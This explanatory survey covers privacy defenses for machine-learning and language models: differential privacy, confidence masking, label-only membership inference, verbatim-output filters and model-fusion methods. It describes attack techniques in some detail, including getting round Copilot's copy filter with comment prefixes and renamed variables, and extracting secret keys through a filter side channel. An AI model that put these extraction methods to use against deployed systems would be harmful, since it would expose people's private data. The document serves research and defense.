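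Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented statements, such as the capitals of fictional places, to test how often a fact must appear before the model learns it. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With noise at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and larger training batches would probably lower these thresholds.

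The same problem can affect groups of people. If only a few patients in a hospital's data have a particular condition, the noise can hide what their records have in common. Clipping also tends to shrink the gradients of unusual records more, because the model predicts those records badly and their gradients are larger. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found reduced fairness in statistical estimates, classifiers and language models, a harm that average accuracy can hide.

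### Fine-tuning a public model privately

VaultGemma appears to be the newest language model of its size pretrained entirely with differential privacy, and researchers were still using it as their example in late 2026. For most developers, it is cheaper to take a model pretrained on public data and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on private records. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a workflow for doing this with the software Google had used for VaultGemma.

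Public pretraining can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy, because the model already has most of the general knowledge it needs. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites ImageNet results in which the best model trained privately from scratch was 39.4% accurate at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images and then privately fine-tuned was 86.8% accurate at ε = 1, about as good as the best models trained on ImageNet alone without privacy.

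Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested private fine-tuning of language models on text with repeated personal details. They inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times each, then prompted the models with the text that came before each one. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, clipping without noise, and DP-SGD at ε = 5. The table gives the lowest number of copies tested at which the attack extracted at least half the details. It also gives the models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which random guessing would score about 33%.

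| Model | Copies: no defense, clipping only | Accuracy: no defense, clipping only, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10, 50 | 79%, 81%, 47% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 10, 20 | 87%, 86%, 74% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 50, 50 | 75%, 78%, 58% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Over 50, over 50 | 54%, 64%, 32% |

The attack extracted nothing from any model trained with DP-SGD, even with ten random continuations per detail. Clipping alone was unreliable. It delayed extraction from Llama but raised the extraction rate for Gemma 3 from 62% to 83% at 50 copies. VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect new data either. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack extracted 46% of the details that appeared 50 times.

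The guarantee at ε = 5 covers one training example, so it proves almost nothing about a phone number that appears in 50 examples. The absence of extraction in that case is therefore an empirical result. Noor and colleagues also used batches of only 64 examples, far smaller than private training normally needs. Larger batches might have preserved more accuracy, but they might also have let the models memorize more, since a model that has learned little from its training data can leak little of it.

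Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, found that membership inference could still beat chance against models trained with DP. They fine-tuned Pythia models with several methods and attacked them using a shadow model trained the same way. On data similar to the pretraining text, the average AUC for the 1-billion-parameter model was 1.00 without DP, 0.78 at ε = 8 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1. On less similar data, it was 0.98, 0.73 and 0.61. An attacker who could compare the model only with the public model it was fine-tuned from did much worse, with average AUCs at ε = 8 of 0.55 on the similar data and 0.51 on the less similar data.

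The paper recommends an ε below 0.1 for sensitive data, but its results at ε = 0.1 are hard to explain. The guarantee at that level should keep the AUC below about 0.55 if members and non-members are otherwise alike. Yet full fine-tuning gave an average AUC of 0.75 on data similar to the pretraining text. Either the two groups differed in some other way, the estimates were unreliable, or the training did not satisfy the stated guarantee. Any of these problems could also have inflated the figures at ε = 8.

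### The pretraining data stay unprotected

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues argue that calling the resulting model privacy-preserving is misleading if its pretraining data came from the open web. People may post their phone number for one purpose without expecting a model to repeat it for another, or someone else may post it without their knowledge. If the model reveals a number from its pretraining data, the fine-tuning guarantee does not help the person it belongs to.

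Marek and colleagues' tests support this concern. After private fine-tuning, Pythia could usually still reproduce most of the pretraining passages it had memorized. With most fine-tuning methods, the number it could reproduce often stayed above 460. Prefix tuning, which trains a small added input instead of the model's own weights, lowered the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that public pretraining helps as much with truly private data as the benchmarks suggest. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, but every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet, so the model has already learned to recognize cats and airplanes. Medical records may have much less in common with public data. The largest pretrained models also have to run on a company's servers, so users must send the company their private data to use them.

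One solution is to pretrain only on carefully chosen text, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. Another is to use differential privacy in both pretraining and fine-tuning, as Noor and colleagues did when they fine-tuned VaultGemma with DP-SGD. That covers both sets of data, but the resulting model did no better than guessing on the sentence test.

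## Hiding or altering confidence scores

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change only what it returns to users. A classifier normally returns a confidence vector, which lists a probability for every class. LiRA and many other membership inference attacks depend on these probabilities. Confidence masking hides or alters them but keeps the predicted label, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

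In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2023) found that an undefended model trained on Purchase100 was more confident on training records than on new ones, with an average difference of more than 25%. This was enough for an attacker to identify over 14% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Returning fewer or coarser scores

Reza Shokri and colleagues tested several simple measures in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the paper that introduced these attacks. A service can return only the label, return scores for only the most likely classes, round the scores, or raise the temperature, which spreads the probability more evenly.

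Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and frogs. An attacker submits two photographs of cats, only one of which was in the training data.

| What the service returns | Training photograph | New photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | Cat 99.2%, dog 0.7%, frog 0.1% | Cat 71%, dog 18%, frog 11% |
| Top class and its score | Cat 99.2% | Cat 71% |
| Scores rounded to the nearest 10% | Cat 100%, dog 0%, frog 0% | Cat 70%, dog 20%, frog 10% |
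| Scores at a temperature of 4 | Cat 68%, dog 20%, frog 12% | Cat 43%, dog 30%, frog 27% |
| Label only | Cat | Cat |

Only the last measure makes the two answers identical. Rounding would hide the difference between 99.2% and 99.99%, but not the one between 99.2% and 71%. A higher temperature narrows the gap, but an attacker who knows the temperature T can undo it. If the service returns the scores q, the original probabilities are

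p_i = q_i^T / Σ_j q_j^T

In the 2016 experiments, returning only the top three of 100 classes left the attack's accuracy on shopping records at 92%. Returning only the top class lowered it to 89%.

### How MemGuard chooses its noise

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding noise to the model's confidence vector to mislead the attacker. Many attackers train a classifier to tell members of the training set from non-members by their confidence vectors. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool a classifier, and researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. MemGuard's noise turns the confidence vector into an adversarial example for the attacker's classifier.

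The defender doesn't know which classifier the attacker will use, so it trains its own, g, and relies on the fact that noise that fools one classifier often fools others. For a confidence vector s, g(s) is the estimated probability that the record is a member. MemGuard looks for random noise n that solves the following problem:

minimize | E[g(s + n)] − 0.5 |

subject to three conditions:

- The class with the highest score stays the same.
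- The average total change, E[‖n‖₁], is at most a budget b.
- The new scores are still probabilities, so none is negative and they add up to 1.

Here ‖n‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores and is at most 2. MemGuard adds noise to move the classifier's output toward 0.5, a random guess, because an attacker who knew that MemGuard always reversed the classifier's answer could reverse it back.

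Solving this exactly is too hard, so MemGuard approximates it.

1. It searches for the smallest change r that brings g to about 0.5 without changing the label.
2. It adds r with probability min(b/‖r‖₁, 1), and otherwise returns the true scores.
3. It always gives the same answer to the same query. If it chose afresh each time, an attacker could repeat the query and work out the true scores from how often each version appeared.

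For the training photograph above, suppose g is 0.9. The smallest sufficient change might move 30 percentage points from "cat", 18 to "dog" and 12 to "frog", so the user would see 69.2%, 18.7% and 12.1%. These changes add up to 60 percentage points, or 0.6. MemGuard always makes this change if its budget is 0.6, but only half the time if its budget is 0.3, in which case the average of g falls only to 0.7.

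Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on hospital records, tissue images from cancer patients, and records of places people had visited. On the location records, the best attack was right 81.1% of the time without a defense. Changing the confidence scores by an average total of about 0.8 reduced every attack they tried to guessing. These included two adaptive attacks, one trained on scores that MemGuard had altered and one that rounded the scores first, but both still relied on the scores.

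The target model in that test was 100% accurate on its training records and 60.3% accurate on new ones. Yeom and colleagues' attack, which labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, would therefore be right about 70% of the time. On the hospital records, the same calculation gives 74%. These figures are close to the 69.1% and 74.2% that Song and Mittal later measured against MemGuard.

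### HAMP: less confident training and random scores

Chen and Pattabiraman's defense, HAMP, changes both the training and the output.

1. It replaces each training label with a much less certain one. In a two-class problem, the target for the correct class might be 60% instead of 100%.
2. It adds a reward for uncertain predictions. With y′ as the softened label, F(x) as the model's prediction and H as entropy, a measure of uncertainty, training minimizes KL(y′, F(x)) − α · H(F(x)). The first term measures how far the prediction is from the softened label, and α sets the size of the reward.
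3. For each query, it also runs the model on a randomly generated input. It returns the scores from that input, rearranged to match the order of the original prediction.

Suppose a model scores a photograph as cat 99.2%, dog 0.7% and frog 0.1%, and gives a random input 25%, 30% and 45% for the same classes. HAMP returns cat 45%, dog 30% and frog 25% for the photograph, so the user learns only the order of the classes.

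The softened labels resemble label smoothing, which made attacks easier in the tests by Khalil and colleagues. But label smoothing normally changes labels only slightly. HAMP's labels had about nine times as much entropy on average as smoothed labels, and HAMP also rewards uncertainty directly. The next table gives Chen and Pattabiraman's results on Purchase100 with different parts of the defense switched on.

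| Parts in use | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.85% | 14.37% |
| Random scores only | 80.85% | 8.51% |
| Both training changes | 81.15% | 1.86% |
| All three | 81.15% | 0.40% |

Across five datasets, HAMP lowered the best attack's average true positive rate from 13.5% to 0.8% and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With MemGuard, the average rate was 6.7%. Most of HAMP's reduction in leakage came from its changes to training, and random scores alone left more than half of the leakage in place.

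### Measuring confidence from labels alone

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) shows how to estimate the hidden confidence. The attacker measures how much a record must be altered before its predicted label changes. Members tend to keep their label under larger alterations.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with two classes. The decision boundary is where the model switches from one class to the other. If the model gives its predicted class a probability p and has the weight vector w, the record's distance from the boundary is

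distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

In a linear model, a record's distance from the decision boundary is proportional to the rescaled confidence that LiRA uses. A record with a confidence of 99% is 3.3 times as far from the boundary as one with a confidence of 80%. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore knows the rescaled confidence up to a constant factor, even if the service never reveals it. Neural networks aren't linear, but they often behave almost linearly close to a given record.

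Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured this robustness in three ways.

- **Augmentation:** The attacker submits shifted or rotated copies of an image and records which ones the model classifies correctly.
- **Boundary distance:** The attacker starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves along the boundary toward the target image, looking for the closest point at which the label changes.
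- **Random noise:** The attacker adds random noise to many copies, or flips random entries in a record of yes-or-no answers, and counts how many copies keep the correct label.

The attacker uses a shadow model to decide how robust a record must be to count as a member. The table shows the accuracy of the noise attack with and without MemGuard, along with a standard score-based attack and Yeom and colleagues' simple attack.

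| Dataset | Simple attack | Score-based attack: no defense, MemGuard | Noise attack: no defense, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays (Texas100) | 73.9% | 84.0%, 50.0% | 80.3%, 80.3% |
| Shopping (Purchase100) | 67.1% | 86.1%, 50.0% | 87.4%, 87.4% |
| Places visited (Location) | 72.1% | 92.6%, 50.0% | 89.2%, 89.2% |
| Census data (Adult) | 58.7% | 59.9%, 50.0% | 58.7%, 58.7% |

MemGuard had no effect on the noise attack because it preserves the predicted label for every input, whatever noise it adds. A label-only attacker therefore receives exactly the same answers as from the undefended model. To remove the membership signal from the labels, a developer has to change some of them, which may reduce accuracy, or retrain the model so that members are no longer farther from the decision boundary than non-members.

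If a score-based attack in the table does much worse than the simple attack, the defense has probably made the score-based attack fail without stopping the leak. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend checking for this gap in any evaluation.

### What label-only attacks cost, and where they are weak

Label-only attacks need many queries. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the score-based attack, which would cost about $0.25 at the prices the researchers cite. Combining the boundary attack with augmentation took about 12,500 queries and beat every other attack. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise attack was the best label-only method. Even with fewer than 100 queries, an attacker could beat the simple attack by 4 percentage points. A service could limit queries per account, but an attacker can open more accounts.

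Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested label-only attacks against defenses that change training. Adversarial regularization held a score-based attack to within 3 percentage points of guessing, but the label-only attacks did significantly better because the model still overfitted. Most forms of regularization left even the simple attack at least 60% accurate. Only very strong weight decay and DP-SGD consistently reduced leakage, and both greatly reduced the model's accuracy when it had no pretraining.

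Augmenting the training data with images shifted by up to 5 pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the score-based and boundary attacks. But it strengthened the augmentation attack, which queries shifted copies of an image, because the model had trained on those copies too. That experiment used every shift in every pass over the data, which is unusual. The augmentation attack still matched or beat the score-based attack on a much more accurate model trained with ordinary random augmentation.

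These experiments used small training sets and badly overfitted models, and measured average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks usually need many queries and struggle to reach a high true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The results therefore refute the claim that MemGuard reduces attacks to guessing, but they don't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

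### HAMP under an adapted attack

Aerni and colleagues tested the HAMP defense on CIFAR-10, choosing settings that gave as much privacy as possible while keeping test accuracy at 88% or more. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ordinary LiRA attack had a true positive rate of 2.1%, compared with 13.4% on the undefended model. The researchers then built a label-only attack, which uses the model's predicted labels but not its confidence scores.

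1. The attacker submits 18 fixed variations of the image, made by flipping and shifting it.
2. The attacker records whether the model classifies each one correctly, which gives 18 yes-or-no answers.
3. Using shadow models trained with the same defense, the attacker fits a logistic regression that estimates from such answers whether the image was a member.

This attack, which uses only the labels a model gives to shifted copies of a picture, achieved nearly three times LiRA's true-positive rate (TPR). Its TPR on mislabeled canaries was 28.5%. If a picture of a frog has the label "truck", a model trained on it may answer "truck" for many of the shifted copies, while a model that wasn't will usually answer "frog". The labels alone can then reveal that the picture was in the training data.

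Chen and Pattabiraman also evaluated label-only attacks, so the difference needs another explanation. Part of it is that they measured leakage over whole datasets rather than on the most exposed images. Aerni and colleagues' attack was probably also stronger, because it used many shadow models to learn how members and non-members respond to the same 18 variations.

HAMP's training changes weaken the membership signal in the labels. On CIFAR-100, the average change needed to alter a member's label fell from 0.342 to 0.289, while the average for non-members rose from 0.226 to 0.234. This cut the difference by about half.

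The random scores may still have hidden some membership information from the label-only attack. When Aerni and colleagues removed them and kept only the training changes, LiRA identified more than twice as many of the mislabeled images as the label-only attack had. They suspect that a stronger label-only attack, with more queries, could match LiRA's result.

At these settings, HAMP's test accuracy was about 88%, compared with about 94% for the undefended model. Some of that gap may be due to data augmentation, which was used to train only the undefended model.

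### What users lose

Masking keeps a model's accuracy but can make its scores much less useful. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose scan has at least a 20% probability of showing a tumor. If the software returns HAMP's random scores, whether a patient crosses that threshold depends partly on chance. If it returns only the label, the clinic can't apply the rule.

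Chen and Pattabiraman acknowledge that random scores may be less useful, but point out that the order of the classes remains correct. The order is enough for a service that suggests the three most likely products, but not for someone who has to weigh the risk of a wrong answer or decide which predictions a person should check.

HAMP's training also distorts the model's confidence, so dropping the random scores would not fully solve the problem. On Purchase100, the model was correct about 81% of the time, but its predictions had an average entropy of about 4.49, close to the maximum of 4.61 for 100 classes. A prediction with that entropy gives its top class a probability of only about 9% if the other classes share the rest equally.

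MemGuard lets the developer limit the average distortion of the confidence scores, but a tighter limit leaves more information in the scores for an attacker to use. Chen and Pattabiraman found that MemGuard delayed each query by 335 to 392 milliseconds, compared with less than 0.4 milliseconds for HAMP.

### Withholding a language model's token probabilities

For a language model, hiding the confidence vector means returning text without token probabilities. Many commercial services do this, or reveal the probabilities of only a few top tokens. Attacks based on perplexity then fail, because the attacker can't look up the probability of each token in a passage.

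He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, first tried attacks that compare the model's continuations of original and altered text. These attacks can work well on fine-tuning data but did no better than guessing on pretraining data. The researchers suggest that models train on most pretraining text only once or a few times, so changing whole words is too crude a test to detect the small effect this has on the model.

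The PETAL attack estimates each token's missing probability by comparing the token's meaning with that of the word the model chooses. Suppose a passage reads "The doctor prescribed aspirin". If the model continues "The doctor prescribed" with "ibuprofen", it probably also gave "aspirin" a fairly high probability. If it continues with "rest", the probability of "aspirin" was probably lower.

1. The attacker takes an open model, whose probabilities are visible, and measures how similar in meaning each real token is to the one the model would have generated.
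2. The attacker fits a straight line that predicts a token's probability from this similarity.
3. The attacker gives the target model the text before each token, sees what it generates, and measures the similarity again.
4. The attacker uses the line to estimate each probability, combines the estimates into a perplexity, and calls the passage a member if the perplexity is low.

The table shows results for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia text.

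| Attack | What the attacker sees | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.64 | 6.2% |
| Least likely tokens only | Token probabilities | 0.66 | 8.8% |
| Altered text, best of three versions | Text only | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| PETAL | Text only | 0.64 | 4.9% |

Withholding the probabilities therefore only slightly reduced the attacker's success, but none of these attacks was strong. The absolute figures may also be too high, since He and colleagues cite work arguing that members and non-members in such benchmarks come from different periods. The comparison is better evidence that attackers can use text instead of probabilities than that models leak their pretraining data.

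Attackers do better when they ask a broader question. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) tried to determine whether a model's training data contained information about a particular person or organization, without having any specific document. Their attack, which borrows from police interview techniques, puts the name and a few known facts into several prompts, measures how similar the answers are in meaning, and passes the results to a classifier. A model trained on text about the target should keep producing related details that the prompts did not contain.

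For people, the attack reached an AUC of up to 0.97 using only generated text. Its five versions had a balanced accuracy 6.0 to 17.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method adapted to the same task. It worked less well for organizations, and its TPR at an FPR of 1% varied between models. Its theory assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone it hasn't read about, but a model can guess a likely nationality or profession from a name. A careful test would therefore need non-members whose details are just as easy to guess. A positive result also doesn't identify the source document.

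Fine-tuned models may be more exposed, as the text-only version of Lu and colleagues' attack on distilled students suggests.

Withholding probabilities protects even less against extraction, because the generated text itself can reveal training data. The prefix-and-suffix test needs only that text. Without probabilities, an attacker can't easily run a beam search or use perplexity to pick out copied passages from a large sample, but a model that has memorized a phone number can still generate it.

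## Blocking verbatim text at output

A developer can catch some copied training text by comparing the model's output with the training data before the user sees it.

The simplest filter compares the model's finished output with the training data and, if they match, has the model try again. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses. The model may assign a memorized passage such a high probability that it produces the passage on every attempt, so the user gets no answer. The filter also misses output that begins with memorized text and then departs from it, because the output as a whole doesn't match. The researchers therefore built MemFree, which checks each token before the model outputs it.

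### Checking each token with a Bloom filter

MemFree works as follows.

1. Before deployment, a program collects n-grams from the training data and stores them.
2. When the model proposes a token, the program joins it to the n − 1 tokens before it, including any in the prompt, and looks up the result.
3. If the store contains that n-gram, the program sets the token's probability to zero, and the model chooses from the remaining tokens.
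4. Otherwise, the model outputs the token and moves on to the next one.

A plain list of n-grams would take up far more space than the text, because nearly every token starts a new n-gram. MemFree instead uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it computes the same positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the n-gram was never added. If all of them are 1, the n-gram was probably added, but other n-grams may have set those bits.

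A Bloom filter can therefore raise false alarms but never misses an n-gram it contains. For N n-grams and a false alarm rate of f, the number of bits it needs is

m = −N · ln(f) / (ln 2)²

A filter needs about 9.6 bits per n-gram at the 1% false-positive rate that Ippolito and colleagues used. Their filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile held only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times and took up 1.6 gigabytes. A filter with every 10-gram would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes. Lookups add almost no delay, since one processor core can do 10,000 of them in about 50 milliseconds.

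A small n blocks ordinary phrases, while a large n lets short copied passages through. Even n = 10 blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

To estimate the harm to normal use, Ippolito and colleagues looked for blocked 10-grams in the reference answers of standard benchmarks. They found at least one in 87% of the summaries of scientific papers. But only 1.4% of the 10-grams in those summaries triggered the filter, barely more than the 1% expected from false alarms. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would make the filter only 50% larger. Long names are a harder problem, because they do match the training text. The filter blocked "Academia de Bellas Artes de San Fernando", for example, so a model could only output a slightly wrong version of that name.

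### Near-copies that pass the filter

MemFree stops nearly all exact copies. GPT-Neo, a 6-billion-parameter model, exactly completed more than 12,000 of 30,000 test passages from the Pile without MemFree and four with it. Each of those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so it was not in the filter.

However, the output can still be almost identical to the original. Suppose the prompt comes from the training data and the model has memorized the next 50 tokens. The filter blocks the first one, so the model outputs a substitute. Any 10-gram that includes the substitute is probably not in the training data, so the model can copy the next nine tokens. The filter then blocks the eleventh token, and the pattern repeats, so tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 change but the other 45 can match the original.

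To evade a verbatim filter through small changes, a model must resume the memorized text after each one, and Ippolito and colleagues found that models often did. The models changed spacing or punctuation, wrote "&" for "and", or misspelled "Wildlife" as "Wildife". A reader would still recognize the passage, and any private facts in it would remain.

The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. In 2022, Copilot had an optional filter that hid suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code on GitHub, ignoring whitespace. The filter blocked a famous function from the video game Quake when the researchers prompted Copilot with the function's first line. When they put a comment symbol at the start of the prompt, Copilot reproduced the whole function as comments. When they gave the variables French names, it produced the same code with French names.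 Even without such prompts, Copilot's output sometimes passed the filter because it had different capitalization or small errors.

Changing the style of the prompt also worked on general language models. Given the first 100 words of 42 open-source software licenses, one version of GPT-3 closely reproduced the continuation of 30. It still did so for 25 when the prompt had double spaces or was in lowercase, and for 13 when it was in all capitals. The model's output tends to follow the prompt's style, so the output would often not match the stored text.

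The filter can also miss short secrets. A phone number may be only a few tokens long, so a 10-gram that contains it also contains some surrounding words. If an attacker gets the model to give the number in a different sentence, the filter won't match it. The 1.6-gigabyte filter also omits anything that occurs fewer than ten times, which probably includes most private details.

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) changes the model's internal activity instead of comparing wording. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates this activity into more interpretable features, to find those that respond more to copyrighted text than to other text, then switches them off while the model writes. On news articles with Google's Gemma 2 model, SCOPE reduced similarity to the source more than a randomly chosen alternative method in 72% of comparisons, compared with 65% for MemFree. Accuracy on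 a general knowledge test fell from 67.3% to 66.7% with SCOPE and to 66.1% with MemFree. The win rates compare methods but don't show how much copying remained, and SCOPE provides no guarantee.

### What a blocked output reveals

A filter that blocks only training text also reveals what that text was. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) call this a side channel, a leak through a part of the system other than the model. If an exact filter blocks every n-gram in the training data, any n-gram the system outputs can't have been in that data.

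To confirm that a passage was in the training data, the attacker has to rule out that the model would have produced other words without the filter. If users can switch the filter off, the attacker compares the output with and without it. If they can't, the attacker repeats the passage several times in the prompt and stops just before the end of the last copy. Almost any capable model would complete the pattern, so if it doesn't, the filter probably blocked the text.

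Debenedetti and colleagues used Copilot's filter to find out when GitHub had collected its training data, by testing code added to a popular project at different times. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code added after October 2021, which suggests the data collection ended around then.

They then used a filter to extract secret keys, which computers use to prove their identity. They added 1,000 keys to a filter for GPT-Neo models but did not train the models on them, so all the information about the keys came from the filter. The attack started from the standard header of a key file and tested possible next tokens one at a time, keeping those that the filter seemed to block. It recovered about 90% of the keys, with around 340,000 queries on average.

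Training with DP-SGD would not prevent this attack, because the filter is built from the original data. Storing only frequent n-grams would hide a unique key from the attacker, but the filter would no longer block that key if the model had memorized it. A developer could also add text from outside the training data to the filter. A blocked passage would then be weaker evidence of membership, but an unblocked passage would still reveal that the text was not in the data.

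Deduplication can leak membership in a related way. Suppose a tool deletes every copy of a duplicated image, and an attacker adds a mislabeled copy of a target image to the training data. The tool deletes both copies if the target was already there; otherwise the mislabeled copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. In tests on CIFAR-10, checking for the wrong label identified 99.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 6.2% for ordinary LiRA. When the tool kept one copy, the attack identified 45.6% of members. That rose to 96.0% when the tool also looked for near-duplicates and the attacker added eight images that each resembled the target but not one another.

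This leak can also undermine differential privacy. When data is deduplicated before DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee covers only the deduplicated dataset, and one record in the original data can determine whether many others stay in it. With 256 planted near-duplicates, Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a system with a stated ε of 1 had a true ε of at least 7.5, and one with a stated ε of 3 had a true ε of at least 22. They still recommend deduplication, because repeated text leaks so much and their attack requires someone to tamper with the training data.

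### Combining models that saw different text

Another way to limit copying is to compare the model with one that never saw the protected text. In 2023, Nikhil Vyas and colleagues proposed a standard for this called near access-freeness (NAF). In its strictest form, a model p meets the standard if, for every prompt x, every output y and every comparison model p_i,

p(y | x) ≤ e^k · p_i(y | x)

If at least one comparison model never saw a passage, that model will usually give a long exact copy a tiny probability, and p can be at most e^k times that probability. For example, if the comparison model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 20%, its probability of producing the whole passage is about 10⁻³⁵. With k = 10, the limit for p is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. With k above about 80, the limit exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer restricts p.

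Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, introduce a practical method based on this idea, called CP-Fuse. The developer divides the training data so that no protected text is in both parts and trains a model on each. For each new token, CP-Fuse combines their probabilities:

log p = α · log p₁ + β · log p₂ + γ

The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program recalculates the weights α and β at every step, giving less weight to the model that has so far assigned the output a higher probability. If the first model starts to reproduce a memorized story, the second assigns the text increasingly low probability, and the weights shift toward the second model. Abad and colleagues proved that each step either brings the two models' expected log-probabilities for the output back into balance or uses the second model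 alone. This explains why copying should stop, but it doesn't quantify how much can occur.

The CP-Fuse experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained for 50 passes over a few thousand examples, enough to memorize them. The table gives the average length of the longest 5% of exact copies for one half of the data. It also gives a plagiarism detector's score for the Python code (1 means copied), the share of new programming problems solved, and a fluency score out of 5 for new stories.

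| Method | Characters copied: Python, abstracts, stories | Plagiarism score | Problems solved | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,470, 1,398, 1,316 | 1.00 | 43% | 2.17 |
| MemFree | 165, 111, 64 | 0.99 | 32% | 1.70 |
| Two models, equal fixed weights | 273, 342, 37 | 1.00 | 45% | 2.15 |
| CP-Fuse | 70, 56, 28 | 0.03 | 47% | 2.17 |

CP-Fuse copied only slightly more than a model that had never seen the examples did, and its output was as useful as before. MemFree shortened the exact copies, but the plagiarism detector still flagged nearly all of the code. MemFree also broke some programs by changing a variable's name partway through.

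These results depend on keeping protected text out of one of the two models, because if both have memorized a passage, neither steers the output away from it. That separation is difficult with web data because popular passages appear on many sites. In *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) tested CP-Fuse with and without overlap between the models' training stories, using a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on short stories. Without a defense, the model reproduced 83% of the stories exactly. CP-Fuse reduced this to zero when the two sets were separate, but only to 49% when each model had 1,500 stories, 500 of them shared.

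### Replacing the probabilities of common words

Prashant and colleagues propose a method called TokenSwap that doesn't require divided training data. It pairs the main model with a very small one, which should have memorized little, and uses the small model only to choose among 110 common words such as "the", "in" and "of". If G is the set of these words, the new probability of each word v in G is

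p(v) = p_small(v) · (Σ_G p_main / Σ_G p_small)

All other probabilities stay the same. Suppose the main model has memorized "the lamp on the table" and, after "lamp", gives "on" 94%, "by" 1% and words outside the set 5%. If the small model gives "on" 10%, "by" 15% and the other words in the set 0%, TokenSwap gives "on" 38% and "by" 57%. Greedy decoding then picks "by", so the output departs from the memorized text.

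For a memorized passage of l tokens, the researchers derive a limit on the probability that it remains extractable:

probability ≤ e^(−γ(1−β)l)

Here γ is the share of tokens that belong to the set, about 23% in ordinary text. β is the average share of the set's total probability that goes to its most likely word. If β were 0.7, the limit would be about 3% for 50 tokens and 0.1% for 100. The proof assumes that each common word disrupts copying independently and that the small model hasn't memorized the passage.

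In a test on 184 passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model tended to memorize, TokenSwap reduced exact copying from 65% to 6%. CP-Fuse reduced it only to 29%, but its second model had trained on the same dataset, which violates the method's main assumption. TokenSwap raised perplexity on other text by about 8% for Pythia and 15% for Llama 3 8B. Scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed, but such tests are probably a poor measure of a method that mainly affects how sentences fit together.

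TokenSwap is better suited to blocking long passages than personal details. A name, phone number or password usually contains none of the 110 words, so the main model can still output it unchanged. Prashant and colleagues also note that the method doesn't address membership inference or more advanced attacks.

### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a second model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They call this the safe model and the more capable one the risky model. For each token, the method finds the probabilities closest to the risky model's that stay within a set distance of the safe model's. The result is a weighted blend:

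p ∝ p_safe^w · p_risky^(1−w)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is as small as the limit allows. The method measures distance by KL divergence, the average of log(p / p_safe) over the blended model's outputs. Each token has a divergence allowance, and any unused part carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks memorized, the response starts with a negative allowance and follows the safe model until later tokens' allowances bring the total back to zero. This helps because copying tends to begin early in a response.

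He and colleagues proved that the divergence for a whole response is at most K, the allowance per token times the maximum number of tokens. This limits copying less strictly than the inequality above because it restricts an average. If the safe model would produce a passage with probability q, the blended model would produce it with probability at most roughly (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

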